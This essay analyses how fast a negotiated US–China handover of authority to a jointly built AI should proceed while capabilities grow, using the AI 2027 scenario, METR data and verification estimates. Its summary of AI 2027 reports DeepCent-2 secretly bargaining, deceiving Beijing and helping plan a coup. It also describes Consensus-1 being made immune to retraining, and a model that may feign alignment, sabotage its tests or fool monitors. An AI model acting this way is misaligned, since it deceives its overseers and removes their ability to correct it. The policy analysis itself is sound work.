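# How fast a negotiated AI handover should go while AI capabilities keep growing

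## What is a negotiated AI handover, and why does its pace matter?

In a negotiated AI handover, rival powers settle their competition over advanced AI by building one system together and then moving authority to it, in steps, from the systems each already runs. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind. The jointly built system, or *joint successor*, might replace the national systems, or leave them running and overrule them whenever they would break the agreement. Authority can mean a formal right to decide or control of the computer chips on which AI runs, and control of the chips may matter more in practice.

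No country has tried a negotiated AI handover. The idea comes from a work of forecasting fiction and older theory about agents that merge.

Pace matters because AI keeps changing while the handover is under way. The handover requires people to count chips, install monitoring equipment and test the new system, which could take years. A joint successor that both governments approved in the first year might, by the third, be much weaker than the national systems it has to restrain. Or it might have improved so much that the approval no longer means anything. Going faster reduces both problems but leaves less time to test a system that neither side could easily withdraw.

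### The Consensus-1 treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a handover in some detail. It is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain shuts off the suspect model and builds a more transparent series, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

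The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues define superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

It does not lead to an agreement between the two countries at first, either. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international research project and a regulatory body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. They agree on nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in or believes that the technical checks would catch cheating. Only in July 2028 is there a deal, which the AIs make themselves. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, knows that it is misaligned. It approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese leadership's knowledge, and the two bargain over how to divide ownership of space. Safer-4 gets most of it because its side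 is stronger.

Neither AI trusts the other to keep the bargain, so they design a third system together, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. That duty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. The governments then approve the plan, but on different information. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing a cover story about a mutually acceptable peace treaty, which has the same enforcement mechanism as the real one. Beijing never learns what its negotiator agreed to, and around 2030 its government falls to a coup that the AIs had been planning for years.

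The physical part of the handover is a chip swap. Chip factories switch to making tamper-evident hardware, which shows whether anyone has interfered with it and runs only AI that complies with the treaty. Each country gradually replaces the chips in its data centres on a matched schedule, so that both finish at about the same time and neither gains by backing out halfway. Inspectors don't need to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips in each country run treaty-abiding AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win something like a civil war against its own machines. The swap starts in August 2028 and takes "several months", and by October the new chips are still a minority.

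The main narrative of *AI 2027* does not state what happens to AI capabilities in those months, including whether Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 keep improving while the old chips still outnumber the new. The treaty, as the story presents it, sets no limit on AI research, and a few details hint that some capabilities keep growing. Robots, factories and new technologies continue to grow exponentially through October, and by 2029 Americans are consulting an "ever-evolving" model named Safer-∞. The story also describes the new chips in July as able to run only Consensus-1, but in August as able to run any treaty-compliant AI, and the looser wording leaves room for better national systems.

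In the scenario, Safer-3 speeds up research on algorithms 200-fold in February 2028. At that rate, three months of research would equal fifty years at the unaided human pace. This figure is inferred from the scenario's numbers and overstates the likely result, since Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns within weeks at such speeds. Even so, the systems at the end of the chip swap could be very different from the ones that agreed to it.

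The "several months" should not count for much as evidence about real handovers, because it is how long a swap takes when superintelligent systems design the chips and direct the factory workers. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this path. They describe its technical assumptions as optimistic and compare their guesses about such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, instead calls for a "verified slowdown" that would stretch development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

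### Trade or merge

A precursor to Consensus-1 appeared in July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) asked why two AIs that wanted to cooperate should trade rather than merge. He began with two companies facing the same choice. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers do not act as the owners want.

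Dai argued that two AIs could merge without the lasting agency costs by creating a third AI and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes by how much an agent wants them). Each original AI would need to check the new one only once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He also relayed a similar suggestion from Tim Freeman, another contributor to the list, that two agents that cannot inspect each other can still build a successor jointly, watch each other do it, and transfer their resources to it.

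In Dai's elegant argument, the parents check the successor and then transfer everything to it, and nothing changes in between. That may be fair for two programs that can move their assets with a few instructions, but it poorly describes two states with data centres, chip factories and armies. Transferring these would take long enough for either state to become stronger, or for the successor to change.

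A second difficulty is that current AI systems do not contain an explicit utility function that engineers could read and average. The parties could still build a system whose values are a compromise between their own, but they would have to judge it largely by how it behaves. They would therefore need a long series of tests instead of Dai's single check, and the results would apply only to the version tested.

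### Five stages

The plan below, which no government has proposed, illustrates the timing problem. In it, two powers agree to go through five *stages*, each with its own tasks and a rule for moving to the next.

1. Declare computing power. Each side lists its data centres and advanced chips, and the other side compares the list with what its intelligence services know. The stage ends when both accept the lists as nearly complete. They will not be fully complete, and *AI 2027* has both countries assume that the other keeps a few secret sites.
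2. Install verification. Engineers fit the declared chips with devices that report what the chips are doing, and inspectors from the other side supervise the work and return to look for tampering. The stage ends when the devices cover an agreed share of the chips and have survived serious attempts to fool them.
3. Build the joint system. The parties agree on a written design: what the system may do, whose orders it follows, which orders it must refuse, and how anyone can amend all this. Then they train it together.
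4. Test it. Each side examines the system with its own staff and its own tools. The stage ends when both sign off.
5. Transfer authority in portions. Each side moves, say, a tenth of its chips to the joint system, waits, checks that the other has done the same, and moves the next tenth.

Under the scenario's treaty, most of this happens very quickly. The AIs strike their deal in July, the factories are converting by August, and the main narrative includes no separate period for testing Consensus-1. An earlier episode suggests why a human government might want one. It also shows that tests can't settle a dispute between rivals unless both trust the people and machines running them. In June 2028, American diplomats suspect that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and they offer the Chinese a set of tests. The Chinese have older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans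 reply that DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, because it may control security at the data centres.

How much AI changes during a stage depends on two numbers. One is the length of the stage. The other is the *doubling time*, the period in which some chosen measure of capability doubles. The measure might be the length of task that an AI can complete, or *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the stage lasts T months and the doubling time is D months, then

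growth per stage = 2^(T/D).

If the measure doubles every six months, a round number used here as an example, it doubles during a six-month stage and grows eightfold during an eighteen-month stage. Over five six-month stages, it grows 32-fold. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR in which the length of coding tasks that AI could handle doubled about every four months from 2024.

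The formula assumes that D stays constant. But AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, and this *automated AI research* could shorten the doubling time in the middle of a stage. *Takeoff speed* usually means how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the race ending, AI matches the best human coder in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence nine months later. A handover that began that March with a two-year timetable would still have fifteen months to run when superintelligence arrived.

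### Two ways to be overtaken

Growth during a handover can go wrong in two places, and the remedies pull against each other.

National systems may surpass the joint one. If the parties fix the joint system's design at the start of stage three but keep improving their own AI, by stage five they will be relying on a system built to an old standard to police newer, more capable ones, and it may miss violations. The verification devices from stage two have the same weakness, since an advanced national AI might find a way to deceive equipment that had withstood every attack its designers could think of. A government whose own AI is now far superior also has less reason to hand over the next tenth of its chips. Political scientists call this last difficulty a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now.

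The other possibility is that the joint system surpasses the design both sides approved, perhaps because the parties upgrade it to keep up with the national systems or because it improves itself. The testers approved a system with particular abilities, and a much more capable version may act differently or reason in ways the old tests cannot assess. In the slowdown ending, for example, people can read Safer-1's reasoning in plain English, but Safer-3, the newest model in February 2028, is transparent only to its predecessor, Safer-2. By April, AIs have written most of the safety case for Safer-4, and some of the staff beg for more time and do not get it.

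Holding a joint system fixed lets the national systems overtake it, but letting it grow to keep up can make it outgrow its design. Consensus-1 shows how difficult this choice can become. Its makers ensured that retraining could not change the treaty, so that neither side could corrupt it, but this also made it hard for both sides together to correct a mistake in it.

Restraining the national systems would ease the dilemma. The parties could agree on a *freeze*, a halt to increases in AI capability under which existing systems may stay in use, or on a *capability ceiling*, an upper limit that they may raise together over time. Either would need protection against a *covert project*, AI development that a party hides from the others. A long freeze can also build up an *overhang*, unused chips or knowledge that would allow a sudden jump if the limits ended. By the scenario's rough estimate,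 if both countries switched off their chips and one secretly kept a cluster with 5% of the former computing power, its research would run at about 5% of the former speed. That might be tolerable for a few months, but over several years it would favour whichever country was better at smuggling, so the case for restraint also depends on the length of the handover.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of 21 November 2026, the American and Chinese governments have a dialogue, but neither has announced an agreement to slow AI development or to build a joint system.

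President Trump received President Xi at the White House in September 2026. The two agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

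Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Treasury released his prepared text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states explicitly that the dialogue does not commit either side to slowing AI development.

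Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The main result on AI concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", in the wording reported by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media reported a broader appeal from Xi to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and described an agreement on basic safety rules, but this claim deserves little weight until either government publishes terms.

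Trump's public remarks that day make a slowdown seem unlikely. He told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Officials still had to work out the details of even the September incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. New American restrictions on advanced chips added to the friction. The two presidents expect to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

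All of this comes before the first of the five stages. Neither government has offered the other a list of its chips. An exchange of testing methods, if it happens, could be useful groundwork for stage four. The military understanding points away from a Consensus-1-style handover, because a rule of constant human involvement would forbid a system whose treaty duties outrank every later human order.

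## How much could AI change during a handover that takes years?

If a three-year handover began now, AI might be able to complete tasks about 50 times as long as today's by the end, or about 5,000 times as long. Both figures are extrapolated from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They differ only in which years of past growth are assumed to repeat.

### The length of tasks

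METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

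*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters often use a doubling time within this range. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave medians of 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after earlier using 5.5.

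The table is only an extrapolation. It extends three of these rates over three years, starting from a horizon of 16 hours and counting 2,000 working hours per year.

| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | about 50-fold | nearly 5 months of work |
| 4 months | 512-fold | about 4 years of work |
| 89 days | about 5,000-fold | about 40 years of work |

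The last row is hard to take literally because nobody has a forty-year task to test an AI on. The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, for mostly the same models.

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and the newest models fail few of the January tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the plausible range ran from under three hours to just over twelve.

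The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

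The gain in ability behind each doubling also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR estimates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a time horizon of about five minutes, so some of the fast growth since 2024 probably came from progress within this easier range. This is a reason to doubt the 89-day figure as a guide to the next three years.

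*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, describes METR's newest tests, which add much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where answers can't be checked automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern is awkward for a handover because approving a joint successor depends on good tests, and models' ability to design them seems to lag behind the abilities that need testing.

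### A wider index

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an index that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into a single score for each model. Researchers can use it to compare models over a longer period than any one test allows, because a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

The best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%.

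At 14 points a year, three years would add 42 points. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored about 17 points higher than o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models. It is less clear how much difference a point makes in practice. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, though at 80% success rather than 50%. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the forecasters' figure. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers and could mislead in the same way.

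Neither measures military strength or bargaining power. METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and apart from the cybersecurity tasks, few resemble anything an army does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model's score also leaves out how many copies of it a country can run and what factories or weapons they could direct. Bargaining power depends on how each side would fare if the talks failed, so a country with the weaker model but three times the chips might still be the stronger party.

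A government would also struggle to judge a rival's best AI from METR's time horizons. METR publishes them only for public models, and a company may use its best systems internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

### When AI does the research

The time-horizon table above assumes a constant doubling time. In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether automated AI research is already shortening the doubling time.

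METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

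If the earlier doubling time was about four months, twice the pace would make it two. Several things count against planning on that figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, which would put the doubling time nearer to three months. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

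METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Governments negotiating a handover would face a worse version of this problem. To agree on a timetable, each would need to know how fast the other's AI was improving, but the best evidence of that might help a rival speed up.

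Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single step up.

### When would progress feed on itself?

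AI progress can speed up without becoming runaway. Better AI can do more research, and more research produces better AI, but each round could yield a smaller improvement than the one before.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. *Software efficiency* is how much useful AI work each unit of computing power provides. When it doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Then

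time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is exactly 1, the number of researchers grows as fast as the amount of research needed for the next doubling, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

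Small differences in r have large effects. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 30 months when r is 1. They take about 20 months when r is 1.5, and almost five years when r is 0.7. (The values of r here are illustrations, not estimates.)

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for this loop, which he divides into three links:

- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
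- More labour increases total research effort. This may fail if researchers have to wait for experiments, which use scarce chips. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed rules out the most severe bottlenecks economists have proposed, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so developers might not discover them without more chips.
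- More effort produces more capable AI. The evidence here is slightly stronger than before, since part of the recent gain came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

He concludes that AI research will probably be fully automated sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately raises his estimate of how likely progress is to explode afterwards. That seems right, because METR's report shows AI helping human researchers while the supply of chips grows, whereas r describes what happens once AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips. A doubled pace under present conditions is therefore compatible with r being above or below 1.

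Software also improves without the loop. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so limiting chips alone would not stop AI capabilities from growing.

### Forecasts and daily work

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecast sharply after METR's report. In August its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

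Their model has used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to automate coding, but nobody knows what horizon length corresponds to that milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is not clear any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. For a treaty, the size of the November revision may matter more than the new date. One report, with most of its key evidence missing, moved the group's forecast by a year or more, which is as long as several stages of a handover might last.

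Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from records of actual work at AI companies. He finds that AI handles tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

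Naam is probably right about the level. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. His case about the growth rate is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at these lower success rates, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The agents seem to be succeeding more often at longer work without becoming dependable on short work. The figures are OpenAI's own, and success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

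That combination would be a problem during a handover, because a national AI could be a serious threat even if it got around a treaty only once in three attempts, while a joint system that failed that often would be a poor guardian.

### Three growth paths

No single doubling time fits all this evidence, so a timetable has to work for more than one path of AI progress. Three paths cover most of the disagreement. In each, some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and changes by round numbers chosen for comparison.

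On the *steady* path, capability doubles every four months throughout. This roughly continues the trend since 2024 in METR's horizons and Epoch's index.

The *accelerating* path also starts with a four-month doubling, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That corresponds to an r of only about 1.2 in the formula above. METR's findings at Anthropic are the best reason to take this path seriously.

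On the path with *slow growth and a sudden jump*, capability doubles every year, then rises 64-fold within a few weeks in month 30.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Accelerating | about 10 | about 400 | nearly 4 million |
| Slow, then a jump | 2 | 4 | 512 |

If nothing slowed the accelerating path, capability would become infinite in month 40. A shortage of chips, energy or ideas would have to slow growth before then, so the 4 million should not be read as a prediction. In the first year, the steady and accelerating paths are nearly indistinguishable given the uncertainty in the measurements, but they diverge widely in the second. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, responds to the same sensitivity to the growth path by advising that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

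The jump could have several causes. Researchers might find a new training method, as happened on a smaller scale with reasoning models in 2024. One side might deploy a system it had kept secret, which would look like a jump to its rival even if the work behind it had been gradual. Or a limit on AI might end when there was a large stock of unused chips ready to use.

The jump is the hardest path to schedule for, although it ends at the same level as steady growth. Two governments can set a timetable for steady growth in advance. If growth accelerates, regular measurements should give some warning, since each doubling arrives a little early, so the parties can shorten the remaining stages or halt. But after 29 months of slow measured growth, both governments would have good reason to think they had time to spare, and they might have lengthened the stages to allow more testing. METR needs at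 least a week or two to measure a new model's horizon, so much of the jump could be over before the two sides had agreed on its size.

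## How long should each stage last?

A stage should last long enough for people to finish the work planned for it, but not so long that AI capabilities grow beyond what the parties approved when the stage began. At recent rates of progress, these two requirements conflict. Installing verification equipment would probably take at least a year, while an approval might stay reliable for only six to eight months.

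### The time the work takes

The most detailed published estimates cover the first two stages, declaring chips and installing verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to design and put in place various ways of checking a rival's compliance.

| Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register AI chips and count them in declared data centres | under 1 year |
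| Jointly monitor the fences and gates of data centres | under 2 years |
| Restrict the connections between groups of chips | under 2 years |
| Fit sensors that record chip activity | 1–3 years |
| Add secure processors to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Replace existing chips with secure ones | 2–5 years |

They had low confidence in most of their estimates and called their assumptions very optimistic. They assumed that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that thousands of workers would be easy to find, so a real stage would probably take longer.

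Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, checking a random sample against each country's list and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips sold before anyone tracked them are harder to find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and chip companies keep customer records.

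Finding out what the chips are doing takes longer. One approach seals an AI chip and a small secure processor inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart expected a simple version that reports only the chip's location to take one to two years to develop, then another year to mass-produce and install.

Building such protections into new AI chips could be more secure, but factories would have to replace most of the chips in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a longer estimate for chips that meter their own computation: 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of them are in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with two to five in the table. Much of the difference may come from different assumptions about urgency.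 Ansari also warns that such schemes depend on a few companies controlling chip manufacturing, and that their control may not last much longer than the development work.

None of these periods begins until somebody pays for the work. In July 2026, twenty months after Scher and Thiergart's report, Astral Codex Ten still described the monitoring technology as one to two years from being ready. Friedman, who criticizes the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

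Governments could shorten the second stage by giving inspectors more access instead of waiting for better devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around chip-based checks and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

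Giving inspectors more access increases the risk of spying. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see a rival's code might have to live on site, with limits on contact with home. They add that if AI is advancing quickly, the secrets could be obsolete within months or a couple of years, which makes this one of the few places in the schedule where fast progress helps.

Based on these estimates, the first stage might take six months to a year. The second might take about a year if engineers had finished developing the devices before the parties signed, and two or three years if they had not. The later stages have no published estimates. Building a joint system could be slow even if training it is quick, because it would need a data centre whose hardware both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think creating such a data centre could take years of collaboration.

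### How long an approval stays valid

An approval becomes outdated when AI changes so much that the evidence for the approval no longer applies. One example is the restriction on connections between chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the connections by looking at the equipment, without reading any code.

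But the restriction assumes a particular way of training AI. Researchers might learn to train across slower connections, or they might use most of their computing power to have existing models write training data, which slow connections would not prevent. In either case, the cables would no longer stop a large training run, even though they would look the same as when the inspectors approved them.

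Rearranging the earlier formula for growth per stage gives a simple model of how much time the parties have. It is a simplification for this purpose, not a published result. If D is again the doubling time, and k is the factor by which AI capability may grow before the parties must test everything again, then

longest stage = D × log₂(k).

The logarithm is the number of doublings in k. For example, fourfold growth is two doublings, so a stage that allows it can last at most two doubling times. The table applies this limit to METR's trend since 2024, the forecasters' usual figure and METR's original long-run trend.

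| Doubling time | Longest stage with fourfold growth | Growth during an 18-month stage |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 178 days | about 70-fold |
| 4 months | 8 months | about 23-fold |
| 7 months | 14 months | about 6-fold |

Eight months is not enough for the second stage, even if the devices are ready when it begins. To keep growth to fourfold over an 18-month stage, the parties would have to lengthen the doubling time to 9 months. Growth would then be less than half as fast as with a four-month doubling time, and about a third as fast as with an 89-day one. A three-year chip replacement programme would need a doubling time of 18 months to stay within the same limit.

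Nobody knows the right value of k. If a system can handle 16-hour tasks at the start of a stage, k = 4 means that the parties will keep relying on their tests until it can handle 64-hour tasks. To estimate a sensible value, they could take the tests that cleared a past model and find how much more capable its successors became before those tests missed something important. Choosing a larger k gains little time, since each doubling of k adds only one doubling time to the stage. To allow an 18-month stage at a four-month doubling time, the parties would have to accept 23-fold growth, and tests from the start of such a stage would probably mean little by the end.

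Splitting a long stage into shorter ones helps more, but the retests add time. Suppose each stage can last at most eight months, including two for a full retest. Eighteen months of work then takes three stages and two years, during which capability grows 64-fold. Engineers must also act on the results of each retest, so if devices installed in the first stage fail in the third, they have to go back to them.

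The model's worst fault is assuming a constant doubling time. On the accelerating path described in the previous section, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, the third takes 5 months and the fifth takes 3.3 months. Growth during an 18-month stage that began a year into the handover would be nearly 900-fold, compared with 23-fold if the doubling time stayed constant. If two governments set all their dates at the start, using the doubling time they had just measured, they would therefore make the later stages, in which they transfer authority, much too long.

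A single growth factor can also hide important changes in what AI can do. AI might become able to defeat a particular sensor after growing by only 50%, which would make a fourfold limit far too loose. The formula's result also depends on how growth is measured. By Epoch AI's estimate of software progress, even a fixed stock of chips would gain fourfold in effective compute in about nine months. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a proposed timetable is too slow, and it can't show that a timetable is safe.

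### A clock that runs during a freeze

If the parties stopped all capability growth, the formula above would allow a stage of any length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why the parties would still have a deadline.

In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly restarts development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it starts from the same AI level with more chips. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

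Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower, and whether both countries would pay for it. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the agreement collapses into a race. Cheating therefore gains a country 2.2 over the race, and complying gains it 1.5. With little time to catch a cheat, inspectors must be more likely to find one in any given month, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At a cost of 27 for each expected detection per month, the shortest workable window for detecting a cheat is

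ln(2.2 / 1.5) ÷ (1.5 / 27) ≈ 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months. From then on, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

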